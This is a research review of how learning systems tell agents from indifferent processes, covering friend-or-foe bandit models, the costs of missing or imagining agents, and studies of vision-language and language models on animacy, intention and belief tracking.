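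One way to detect an agent is to check whether the environment reacts to the learner's strategy, meaning the probabilities with which the learner chooses its actions. An indifferent environment behaves the same whatever the strategy. A friend or foe knows something about the strategy, perhaps from past rounds or from spying, which a friend uses to raise the learner's reward and a foe uses to lower it.

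### From foe to friend on one scale

The first example is a set of four slot machines, each with two arms. In every round, the machine hides a reward behind one arm, and the player wins it by pulling that arm. One player chooses an arm by coin toss in each of 1,000 rounds. Another pulls the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. Both pull each arm about equally often, so a machine that ignores the player's strategy should pay them about the same.

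The machine places the reward according to this rule:

P(placement) ∝ usual probability of the placement × exp(β × player's expected reward from it)

At β = 0 the machine keeps to its usual habits. A positive β shifts the reward towards the arm the player is likelier to pull, and a negative β shifts it away. The further β is from zero, the more the machine departs from its habits. All four machines usually put the reward behind the second arm 60% of the time, and the rule then gives these chances of winning:

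| Machine | β | Tossing a coin | Always the first arm | Always the second arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 64% | 80% |
| Hostile | −1 | 50% | 20% | 36% |
| Very hostile | −2 | 50% | 8% | 17% |

The coin-tosser wins half the time on every machine, because a player with no preference gives the machine nothing to help or exploit. Tossing a coin is therefore safe, but the coin-tosser can never find out which machine is friendly.

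The rule has the same exponential form as MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, with the learner's reward as the goal. β therefore measures how strongly something tends to help or hinder the learner, rather than whether it is an agent. If the learner is a car, a falling rock and a pedestrian who wants to get home but doesn't care how the car's journey goes would both have a β near zero.

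### When both sides adjust

The learner has a parameter of its own, α, which sets how far it can depart from its default strategy. Ortega and Legg combine the two sides in one formula:

J = expected reward − (1/α) × learner's departure from its default − (1/β) × environment's departure from its default

Ortega and Legg measure each departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The learner always tries to raise J. The environment raises it too if β is positive and lowers it if β is negative. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Ortega and Legg prove that an equilibrium always exists, and find one by repeatedly moving each strategy a small step towards the best response to the other.

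A foe pushes the learner to randomise, while a friend rewards it for being predictable and can also change which action is best. Ortega and Legg tried a machine with four arms whose average payoffs ran from −0.2 to 0.2. The arm with the highest average had the steadiest payoffs (a standard deviation of 1), and the arm with the lowest average had a standard deviation of 2. The learner mostly pulled the arm with the highest average when the machine was indifferent, but switched to more variable arms as the machine became friendlier.

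It did so because variable payoffs are easier to shift. When payoffs follow a bell curve, a friendly machine raises the average by β times the variance. At β = 1, the increase is 1 for the steadiest arm and 4 for the most variable one, although the experiment cut off extreme payoffs, which would reduce these gains. A learner that mistook the friendly machine for an indifferent one would keep pulling the steady arm and lose most of the help.

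In another experiment, the learner chose a line to divide 25 points into two classes, and the environment chose the labels. When the learner's strategy was fixed, a slightly hostile environment (β = −0.1) mostly shifted the labels of one class towards the dividing line. A more hostile one (β = −1) flipped nearly all of them. Once the learner could respond, it randomised its line slightly and did much better.

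Ortega and Legg set β themselves in all of these experiments, so the learner never had to work out whether it faced a friend or a foe. They suggest estimating β from past rounds, as Ortega, Kim and Lee did for slot machines with bell-curve payoffs in *Reactive bandits with attitude* (2015). They also suggest checking whether the environment's moves still depend on the learner's strategy once the learner's actual action is known, which would show whether the environment reacts to the learner but not whether the reaction is friendly.

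### A prize in one of two boxes

Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes, and the learner can open only one. An indifferent process puts the prize in the left box 80% of the time. A hostile agent puts it in the box the learner is less likely to open, and a helper puts it in the box the learner is more likely to open. If the learner is equally likely to open either box, it wins half the time, no matter which of the three placed the prize.

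| Learner's strategy | Indifferent process | Hostile agent | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the left box | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we leave out the helper for now and the agent is hostile with probability h, always opening the left box earns 0.8 × (1 − h) on average, so choosing at random is better once h exceeds 0.375. Opening the left box more often than the right, but not always, never earns more than the better of these two strategies.

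The possibility of a helper raises the threshold for choosing at random. If there is a 20% chance of a helper, choosing at random is better than trusting only when h, the probability of a hostile agent, exceeds 0.425. Choosing at random loses 0.3 per round if the process is indifferent, but 0.5 if there is a helper, the same amount a trusting learner loses to a hostile agent.

Evidence can change h quickly. Suppose the learner starts with h at 10%, rules out a helper and always opens the left box. An empty box is five times as likely with a hostile agent as with an indifferent process, so one empty box raises h to 36% and a second to 74%. Finding a single prize would rule out this hostile agent, but not one that lets the learner win a few times first.

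The threshold also depends on the stakes. Caution pays when the probability of a foe exceeds

cost of needless caution / (cost of needless caution + cost of misplaced trust)

which is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 for the boxes without a helper. An experiment by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, had much higher stakes. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. Their cautious learner assumed the worst about whether the world was risky.

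When 99% of worlds were risky, a learner that had put the risk at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the cautious learner. When 99% were safe, the cautious learner's median regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a learner that correctly expected safety. The reported regrets imply that one pull of the better arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. Caution is therefore better on average when the probability of a risky world exceeds about 4%.

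The trap in this experiment is a fixed hazard that doesn't react to anything, so the result is about caution in general. A Bayesian learner with the right prior did exactly as well as the cautious learner in the risky worlds. The trusting learner failed because its prior was badly wrong.

### Learners against a friend and a foe

The two boxes are a simplified version of a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which Ortega and Legg wrote with Orseau and others. A learner walks through a room and opens one of two boxes. Depending on the room, a friend, a foe or chance has placed the reward. The friend and foe predict the learner's choice from its past choices. The researchers trained two standard learning programs in each room separately, so neither program had to tell the rooms apart.

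Both programs, A2C and Rainbow, did well with the friend. With the foe, A2C learned to choose at random and came close to the best score possible with a fixed strategy. Rainbow normally takes the action it rates highest, plus a few random moves for exploration. It learned to walk into a wall until a random move sent it left or right. This worked until the rate of random moves fell to 1%, which made Rainbow almost predictable again.

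Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that learners of Rainbow's general type cannot avoid such trouble. Against someone who predicts their strategy and tries to thwart it, these learners could settle only on an even mixture of the two choices. They never settle, because a learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action never mixes evenly.

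*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the foe's boxes again, with a reward of 50 in one and a loss of 50 in the other. In a version without the walk, a learner that ignored the foe averaged about −20. One that tracked the foe's recent placements got about 0, and one that modelled the foe as learning from its choices got about 40. The foe always put the reward in the box that the learner had opened less often lately, so a learner that understood this could open that box.

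Overestimating an opponent's sophistication also did harm. A learner designed to outwit opponents that were modelling it failed to exploit a simpler one. In a game of Chicken, where standing firm pays off only if the other player gives way, a learner stood firm because it expected its opponent to yield. The opponent never did, and both lost 4 per round. A learner that considered several kinds of opponent recognised that this one would not yield and gave way, losing only 2.

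Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, found a similar benefit from modelling the opponent in a coin-collecting game. Their program kept its beliefs about the adversary separate from its model of the game's physics and beat a learner that ignored the adversary. In both papers, the designers told the learner that there was an opponent and let it see the opponent's moves afterwards. The experiments therefore show the value of modelling a known agent, but not how a learner would find one.

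### The danger of missing an agent

A system that fails to recognise an agent will not expect it to react. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving does better in the trial. But if many such cars are on the road and people know they always drive carefully, drivers may cut them off more, which would slow journeys and remove some of the safety benefit. There are already reports of people bullying cautious self-driving cars. Careful driving may still be the right policy, but the trial overestimated its benefits because other drivers couldn't adapt to it.

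A system that fails to recognise an agent also can't deliberately cooperate with it. A robot that mistakes a colleague for a moving obstacle can steer round them, but it has no reason to signal, wait for an answer or make itself predictable so that the colleague can help.

The third danger is in systems meant to work out what people want. Such a system must first identify the people, and it will give no weight to the wishes of anyone it misses. It may carefully satisfy the person giving it instructions while treating someone else in the room as an object. The physical danger is more immediate, as in the fatal crash of a self-driving car that assigned no goal to a pedestrian.

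### The danger of seeing one that is not there

Needless caution has a downside even if nothing goes wrong. Aryal and colleagues describe a machine with two arms. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities change unpredictably. Their cautious learner always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so no matter how often the first arm paid more, because a hostile agent might have arranged those payments as bait. If there is no such agent, the learner ignores useful evidence forever.

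A system that gives way to agents can also be fooled by decoys. Someone who wanted to stop a self-driving car could stand a mannequin at the kerb, and a competitor could keep a trading program busy with orders from invented traders. People have more reason to fake an agent when the system responds reliably to anything that looks like one.

A system designed to help could also serve something that wants nothing. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal even for a thermostat, and if the system treated that goal as a wish it should satisfy, it would take time or resources from real people. Language-model agents have already been wrong about who they were dealing with.

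Imagining an agent can still be useful if the designers do it on purpose. Ortega and Legg suggest that a learner trained in a simulator could prepare for differences from the real world by treating them as the work of an adversary. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that some common training methods already do this implicitly. By penalising a policy for departing too far from a default, or for being too predictable, these methods protect it against an imaginary adversary that can change the rewards within limits. Nobody has to believe the adversary exists, and the limits on its power also limit how cautious the policy becomes.

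### Whether missing an agent is always worse

Zarncke considers missing an agent more dangerous than seeing one that is not there, but gives no argument for this. The usual argument is that an animal that hears a rustle in the grass loses a little energy if it runs from the wind, but may die if it ignores a predator. This is a good reason to set a low threshold for detecting agents when the stakes are that uneven, as they often are when a car approaches something that might be a person.

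It does not hold in general, as the two-box example shows. A learner that mistakes a helper for an indifferent process and always opens the left box loses nothing, because the helper puts the prize there. The learner may lose the most when it mistakes an indifferent process for a helper. It would predict that the prize follows its choice, so it might settle on the right box and earn 0.2 instead of 0.8. That is a loss of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for failing to detect a hostile agent.

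How often each error occurs also matters. A car that braked hard for every plastic bag would rarely hit a pedestrian, but other cars would often hit it from behind. If real agents are rare enough, many false alarms that each do little harm can together do more harm than an occasional miss.

A system can avoid some of the harm from these mistakes by keeping the probability that something is an agent and applying a different threshold to each decision. A 5% chance that a shape by the road is a person is enough reason for a car to slow down, but not to unlock its doors.

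## Vision-language models watching people, balls and triangles

A vision-language model takes images or video with text and answers in text. Its developers don't set a threshold for recognising agents when they train it, but its answers can show how readily it treats things as agents, and whether it tends to miss real agents or to see ones that are not there.

### A girl, a ball and two objects that swap places

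In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) adapted Woodward's experiment with the hand and the two toys. They made 100 videos with an animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, and 100 with an inanimate one, such as a ball.

In the animate videos, two objects are at the top of the screen, and the actor comes in from the bottom and goes to one of them. The screen turns grey, and when the picture returns, the objects have swapped places. The viewer then chooses which of two images shows what happens next. In one, the actor goes to the same object in its new place. In the other, it goes to the same place, where the other object now is.

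The inanimate videos are much the same, except that a pendulum pushes the ball towards one of the objects. The predictions Treger and Ullman count as correct are that an animate actor will follow its object and that a pushed ball will repeat its path.

Each of 200 adults watched one video, and eight models received all 200 videos as still frames. The models got two frames per second of video, up to ten per video. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

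| Viewer | Animate actors | Pushed things |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |

Of the eight models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus did not differ significantly from the adults on either kind of video. Five scored between 35% and 53% on animate actors. Yet when asked whether each actor was animate, the models were right 98% of the time on average. Treger and Ullman conclude that these models, unlike infants, can recognise that something is animate without correctly predicting what it will do.

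### Telling agents apart and leaning one way

That conclusion fits GPT-4o better than Claude Opus 4.6. Both did badly on animate actors, but Opus clearly treated the two kinds of actor differently. It predicted that the actor would follow its object in 37% of the animate videos and only 6% of the others, while GPT-4o predicted this in 35% and 40%.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to distinguish two things from their bias towards one answer. A hit here is a prediction that an animate actor will follow its object, and a false alarm is the same prediction for a pushed ball. The theory assumes that each video gives the viewer an impression, strong or weak, that the actor will follow its object. The strengths of these impressions form one bell curve for animate actors and another for pushed balls, and the viewer predicts following whenever the strength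 exceeds some threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Bias is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer can't tell the two kinds of video apart. A negative bias means the viewer predicts following too readily, and a positive bias means the opposite.

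GPT-5.2 had a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 42%. The corresponding z-scores are 0.99 and −0.20, which give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.40. Treger and Ullman did not calculate sensitivity or bias, so both figures are new calculations from their accuracy table.

| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 1.20 | −0.40 |
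| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 2.21 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 distinguish the two kinds of actor about equally well but err in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 often makes the false agent error, predicting that a pushed ball will pursue an object. Opus 4.6 often makes the missed agent error, predicting that a girl will repeat her path as a ball would. Without these biases, each model would be right about 73% of the time on both kinds of video.

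Which bias does less harm depends partly on how common agents are. Suppose there are 1,000 things, of which 100 are agents, and a model treats each thing as an agent if it predicts that the thing will follow its object. At these rates, GPT-5.2 would miss 16 agents and mistake 378 other things for agents, while the figures for Opus 4.6 would be 63 and 54. Opus would make fewer mistakes in total, 117 compared with 394. If half of the things were agents, GPT-5.2 would make fewer, 290 compared with 345.

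The remaining four models had a d′ between −0.30 and 0.08, so they performed roughly at chance and a different threshold would not help.

With 100 videos of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so the adults' lead over GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. Qwen 3.5 Plus's lead over the adults is about twice its standard error, but the adults' d′ may be a little too low because it pools people who answered only once each. If some favour one answer and some the other, pooling makes them look less sensitive than they are.

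A larger uncertainty is what the models were responding to. Only the inanimate videos contain a pendulum, so a model could sort the videos by whether one appears, regardless of whether the actor is alive. In the animate videos, the actor both looks alive and moves by itself. Videos of a ball that starts moving on its own, or of a dog pushed by the pendulum, would show which of these cues mattered. Infants can use movement alone. Treger and Ullman describe a study by Luo and Baillargeon in which five-month-olds saw a box move across a table by itself and then expected it to keep going to the same object.

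A girl who has gone to a cake once also may not follow it to the other side. A quarter of the adults thought she would go to the same place again. A model that gives this answer may be treating her as an agent with a favourite spot.

No one seems to have published results for newer models on these videos. Newer models would probably do better, because scores rose quickly between the tested generations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen VL Max all had a d′ close to zero, while their successors reached between 1.2 and 2.2.

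### What a single label adds

Treger and Ullman also trained networks on a simpler version of the task to test whether learning about animacy first helps. One network listed what was in each picture, such as "cake, bag, girl", and a second network used the lists to predict whether the actor would go left or right. They compared this with an otherwise identical system whose lists also had a label for whether the actor was animate. The label was an arbitrary mark, and the system was given no information about what it implied.

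With 320 training examples, the system with the label reached 100% after 100 passes through the data. The system without it reached about 80% after 1,000 passes, and four times as many examples raised this only to 87%. The gap was larger with actors that had not appeared in training. The system with the label again reached 100%, but the other reached only 65%, even though each example now showed how the actor had behaved on one earlier occasion.

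This comparison favours the system with the label, because in these data the label determines the answer. Once a system knows that the actor is animate, it only has to find where the object went. A further experiment was fairer because both systems received the same pictures, including two extra frames that showed whether the actor moved by itself. One system first learned from 320 examples to classify actors as self-moving or not, then used the result as its label. After 640 more examples, it was nearly perfect at the prediction task. The other system had to learn everything at once. It reached about 60% with 640 examples and 85% with the largest set, after Treger and Ullman had doubled the number several times.

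So a system can learn the distinction from movement and then needs much less data to predict what things will do. But the rule in these data has no exceptions, whereas real people often repeat a path out of habit and a robot vacuum cleaner sets off by itself. Treger and Ullman suggest training the visual part of vision-language models on such early concepts, but they have not yet tried it.

### Describing triangles

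A model can recognize the girl and the ball by their appearance and use what it knows about girls and balls, but a triangle's appearance doesn't help in this way. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed nine models a set of silent animations that psychologists developed in the tradition of Heider and Simmel's film. Each lasts about 20 seconds and shows two triangles.

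Four of the twelve clips are "mentalising" clips, in which one triangle tries to influence what the other thinks, for example by coaxing, mocking or deceiving it. Another four are goal-directed, with one triangle chasing or following the other. In the last four, the triangles drift at random. The models had to describe what happened in their own words, and the prompt did not mention thoughts or intentions.

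Three other language models then scored each description, using a scheme that human raters had applied to people's descriptions in earlier research. The intention score, from 0 to 5, measures how far a description attributes deliberate intentions to the triangles. The appropriateness score, from 0 to 3, measures how well it fits the script of the clip.

| Clips | Intention | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
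| Mentalising | 2.31 | 0.94 |
| Goal-directed | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Random | 0.92 | 2.57 |

In a 2002 study, typical adults averaged 4.3 for intention and 1.7 for appropriateness on the mentalising clips. All nine models scored lower on both. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest intention score of the models, 3.08, followed by GPT-5.5 with 3.00. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.25 and Grok 4.3 scored 1.00.

The models rarely identified agents in the random clips, and Zhang and colleagues found that they scored fairly close to typical adults on the goal-directed clips. The models had most difficulty with the mentalising clips, which required working out what one triangle wanted another to think. A model that describes one triangle as following another around a box has recognised that the first triangle has a goal, but has missed that it is trying to coax the other one out.

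Zhang and colleagues stress that the models' two average scores on the mentalising clips, taken together, are much closer to those of autistic adults (2.9 and 0.5) than to those of typical adults. They say this is not a diagnosis of any model. The comparison adds little, because the models' intention score is lower than either group's and there were only two groups to compare them with.

### Stills, model judges and literal descriptions

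The models received each clip as a single image instead of a video, with 16 frames arranged in a grid and numbered in order. Five of the nine models gave the mentalising clips the highest intention score and the random clips the lowest, but none did so without the frame numbers. Some of the models' apparent failure to recognise intention was therefore trouble working out the order of the frames.

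To choose a format, Zhang and colleagues compared the grid with real video on three clips, using the older model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their results imply that the intention scores differed by about 0.7 points on average. This difference is too small to explain the 2-point gap between the nine models and typical adults, but a test of one model on three clips is weak evidence that the format isn't a major cause.

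Two further checks used four of the models. Reversing the order of the frames barely changed the score for the mentalising clips (2.56 instead of 2.65), or even the appropriateness score. This is odd, because coaxing someone out of a box looks quite different backwards, and reversing Heider and Simmel's film did change the stories people told. The models were apparently responding to features that don't depend on the direction of time, such as how close together the triangles were.

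When the models saw only a single frame, the difference in intention scores between mentalising and random clips shrank from 1.67 to 0.48. The score for mentalising clips fell to 1.96, about three quarters of the usual figure, while the score for random clips, which show no intention, rose from 0.98 to 1.48.

The scoring is another weak point, because models judged the models' descriptions while human raters judged those written by people. Zhang and colleagues tested the three model judges on 14 examples with known human scores, and each judge came within half a point every time. But no person rated the nine models' descriptions. An early version of the judges' instructions included the average human score as a guide, which made the comparison with people partly circular. Removing it lowered the models' intention score on the mentalising clips from 2.46 to 2.31. There were only four mentalising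 clips, so one confusing clip could shift the average noticeably.

A low score may also reflect how a model describes things more than what it can recognise. The woman who described Heider and Simmel's film in geometric terms could presumably also have seen a fight in it. Zhang and colleagues don't report telling the models to treat the triangles as persons. Doing so would help to show whether the models miss the intentions or recognise them but leave them out of their descriptions.

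Another of their experiments suggests that models can have the relevant information and not use it. The model and a "director" look at coloured blocks from opposite sides of a table, and a partition hides one block from the director. If the director asks for the largest block, the right choice is the largest one that the director can see. The models correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71% of the time, but chose the right block only 12% of the time. When they had to list those blocks before choosing, they were right 59% of the time. Similarly, Treger and Ullman's models recognised animate actors almost perfectly but often did not use that information to predict where the actors would go.

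Models are better at recognising intentions in everyday scenes. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 models on people's intentions in 100 single images, mostly of ambiguous social situations. All the models beat random guessing, and the best came close to human accuracy. Gao and colleagues point out that similar images may have been common in the training data, and that people too can often read an intention from its context without imagining the other person's point of view. These results are weak evidence of how a model would treat an agent that looked unfamiliar.

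### Benchmarks from infant studies

In 2021, two groups turned experiments on infants into large benchmarks for machines. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses simple shapes in a grid seen from above. Each test begins with eight short videos of an agent, followed by a plausible and an implausible ending. Surprise is measured by the system's largest prediction error, and the system passes if this is higher for the implausible ending, so random guessing scores 50%.

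In the task based on Woodward's study, the agent keeps going to one of two objects, which then swap places. Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks on up to 28,000 examples of simpler scenes. Two of the networks scored 48% on this task, because they usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The third scored 26%, because it had learned which place the agent went to instead of which object.

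In at least 93% of cases, all three correctly expected an agent to stop making a detour once the obstacle was gone. But the benchmark also includes agents that took the same detours when nothing was ever in the way. Infants form no expectation about such an agent. Two of the networks scored 50% and 57% on this test, which means they expected efficiency from almost anything that moved. Muppidi's model might fail in the same way, since it was never tested with this control.

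*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) used three-dimensional animations and added harder inferences. In one scenario, an agent jumps behind a screen, which then falls to reveal either a wall that explains the jump or nothing that does. In another, the agent will climb a medium-sized wall for one object but not for another, so it should choose the first when both are available.

Individual people ranked the endings correctly 91% of the time. An extended version of ToMnet, the network Rabinowitz and colleagues built to predict what other agents do, scored 90% when its training covered every type of trial, but 65% when Shu and colleagues left out the type they were testing. In one such case, the network gave a higher surprise score to an agent going round or over a wall than to one passing straight through it in 95% of comparisons. A program with built-in physics and planning, which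 inferred an agent's preferences from its path, scored 96%, and 94% on types it had not trained on.

A similar program soon solved most of the grid benchmark. The program, described in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022), estimates which objects each agent prefers and how efficiently the agent moves. If an agent wanders at first, the program lowers its estimate of the agent's efficiency and no longer rates a detour as unlikely. It scored 99.7% on the preference task and 97% on the test with inefficient agents.

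These high scores don't show that the programs can find agents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave theirs direct access to the state of the grid, and the main results of Shu and colleagues use data in which every item is labelled as an agent, object or obstacle. Current vision-language models seem to have no published scores on either benchmark.

The closest match is a newer set of animations from *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Two shapes move among walls and objects, and the viewer has to pick each shape's goal from 36 options and say whether the two are friendly, neutral or adversarial. People were right 78% of the time about goals and 89% about relations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, scored lower. In 2023, *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* also found that no model it tested came close to people at judging whether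 one figure was helping or hindering another.

The best program was again one that simulates physics. It guesses each shape's goals and strength and how the shapes relate to each other, simulates what would follow, and revises its guess where the simulated paths differ most from the actual ones. It matched people in most kinds of scene, but it needs many simulations for each scene and is given the position of every object.

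In the hardest scenes, both shapes had the goal of moving the same object, but to different places. People identified the goals in 76% of these scenes, and the simulation program did so in 59%. A network trained on example videos misclassified the relationship between the shapes in every one, often labelling rivals as partners. In a tug-of-war, both sides hold the same object and move with it, much as they would if they were carrying it together. The difference is in the forces, which the simulation program models but the network has to infer from the movement.

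## How language models decide which things in a text have minds

A language model that receives only text has to infer from the words whether something has a mind, because it can't see how the thing looks and moves as it could in a video. Some languages mark living things in their grammar. English shows animacy mainly through the verbs and adjectives that can go with a noun. For example, a sailor can cry, think or be foolish, but an oar normally can't.

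Stories often portray inanimate things as alive, so a language model that has learned that peanuts in general are not alive must still detect when a particular peanut is. If it treated a talking peanut in a story only as food, it would miss an agent.

### The peanut in love

In 2006 Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum tested how people adapt to stories in which objects act like people. In one, a woman sees a peanut dancing, smiling and singing about a girl he has just met. They measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is stronger when a word fits its context badly. After this story, the N400 was weaker when the peanut was described as "in love" than when it was described as "salted".

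Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, repeated these experiments with ten language models that are now several generations old: versions of GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA. In place of the N400 they used surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the text before it)

A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word that it gives a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10.

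One set of 60 stories casts either a person or an object in the same role. In one story, for example, a nurse comforts either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. People had a strong N400, a brain response to unexpected words, when they first heard about the oar, but by its third mention the response was no stronger than for the sailor. The models' surprisal for the objects also fell steeply, but at the third mention it was still significantly higher than for the people in all but the largest models.

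Repetition alone could explain this drop, because language models tend to copy words from earlier in a text. Another set of stories avoids the problem by ending with a new word. After a story about a diamond that eats erasers and likes to sing, every model on average gave "foolish" a higher probability than "valuable" as a description of the diamond. The large models did so in over 90% of the stories. Without the story, "valuable" was more likely.

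The models adapted less well to a third set, in which a peanut has a big smile and is then amazed to have won the lottery. In people, the N400 fell sharply between the first sign that the peanut was alive and the next. The models' surprisal fell only slightly. In every model it was still higher for the peanut's amazement than for a man's, though the difference was smaller in larger models.

*Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) reports similar tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Word probabilities aren't available for some of these models, so the researchers asked each model to rate its surprise from 0 to 30. The models rated an apple pie that chats about recipes as surprising at first and much less so later on, and again only the largest models matched people by the third mention.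 These ratings are weaker evidence than surprisal, because a model may have learned how surprising people find a talking pie and give that rating regardless of its own predictions.

### Association or adaptation

A model might also predict "in love" without treating the peanut as alive, because singing, smiling and being crazy about a girl make love a likely topic whatever the character is. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, raised this possibility after testing six Dutch models on the original stories. The story reduced the advantage of "salted" over "in love" in all six models, and in two of them "in love" became the more likely ending. Hanna and colleagues take the objection seriously because Michaelov and colleagues also built a simple model that can rely on the surrounding words and ignore the peanut.

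Hanna and colleagues therefore reduced the context to one verb. They wrote 10,000 sentence openings such as "The chair spoke and began to", and compared each model's next-word predictions with its predictions after "The chair began to" and after the same shorter opening with a person as the subject. Adding the verb moved every model's predictions towards those for a person. In the OPT models, and by a small margin in the LLaMA models, predictions for the speaking chair were closer to those for a person than to those for the ordinary chair.

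The effect varied widely. After "The kilt commented and started to", one model's most likely next word was "walk", but after "The telephone sighed and began to" it was "ring". Verbs for mental acts had a slightly stronger effect than verbs for physical ones, perhaps because writers often say that objects dance but rarely that they volunteer.

This test weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a single verb is still a cue. A useful further test would compare the peanut story with one in which the woman dances and sings about a peanut that just lies there. The two stories would use nearly the same words, so only a model that tracked who was singing would predict that the singing peanut is in love and the other one is salted.

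No one seems to have published results on the peanut stories for models from 2025 or 2026. In all of these experiments, larger models responded more like people, so current models would probably adapt about as fully as people do.

### From the verb to the next noun

Researchers have since looked for the parts of a model that handle animacy. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied GPT-2 and three newer small models, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They used pairs of openings such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or event. For each opening, they compared the model's average score across several hundred nouns for people with its average across several hundred inanimate nouns. The models gave the correct group the higher average on both openings in 45% to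 50% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The researchers looked for a circuit, a limited set of connections that produces the behaviour, using only pairs that a model got right. They ran the model on the "blinded" opening but set some connections to their values from the "examined" opening. If the preference for a person returned, those connections were enough to produce it. Restoring at least 85% of the difference between the two openings took 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 and 7% to 13% in the other models. Disabling only the 20 most important connections left less than a tenth of the difference in every model.

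These circuits were partly specific to the task. With different sentences and with names in place of common nouns, they chose correctly between 5% and 52% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they have not found a single mechanism for animacy. The circuits also predict what kind of noun should come next, whereas the peanut example is about whether something already in the story is alive.

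### Reading and changing two beliefs

Predicting what a character with a mind will do in a story often requires knowing what the character believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tests whether a model's activations contain information about what a character believes separately from the facts of the story.

In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers then add a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". An all-knowing narrator would consider this true in both versions, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap.

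They used linear probes, the simplest kind of probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(Noor believes the statement) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Because a linear probe can compute so little by itself, its success suggests that the activations already contained the information in a simple form.

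The researchers trained two probes on each attention head of the model Mistral-7B, one for the narrator and one for the character. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could detect what was true for the narrator. On most heads they couldn't detect the character's belief, but on a group in the middle layers they did so with over 80% accuracy. A character probe can't succeed just by detecting whether Noor saw the swap, because each version of the story comes with one statement she believes and one she doesn't.

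To find out whether these activations affect the model's answers, the researchers pushed them in the direction that meant "true for the character, false for the narrator". The table shows the percentage of questions about beliefs that each of two models answered correctly. "Both" means the model answered correctly for both versions of the same story.

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both |
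|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

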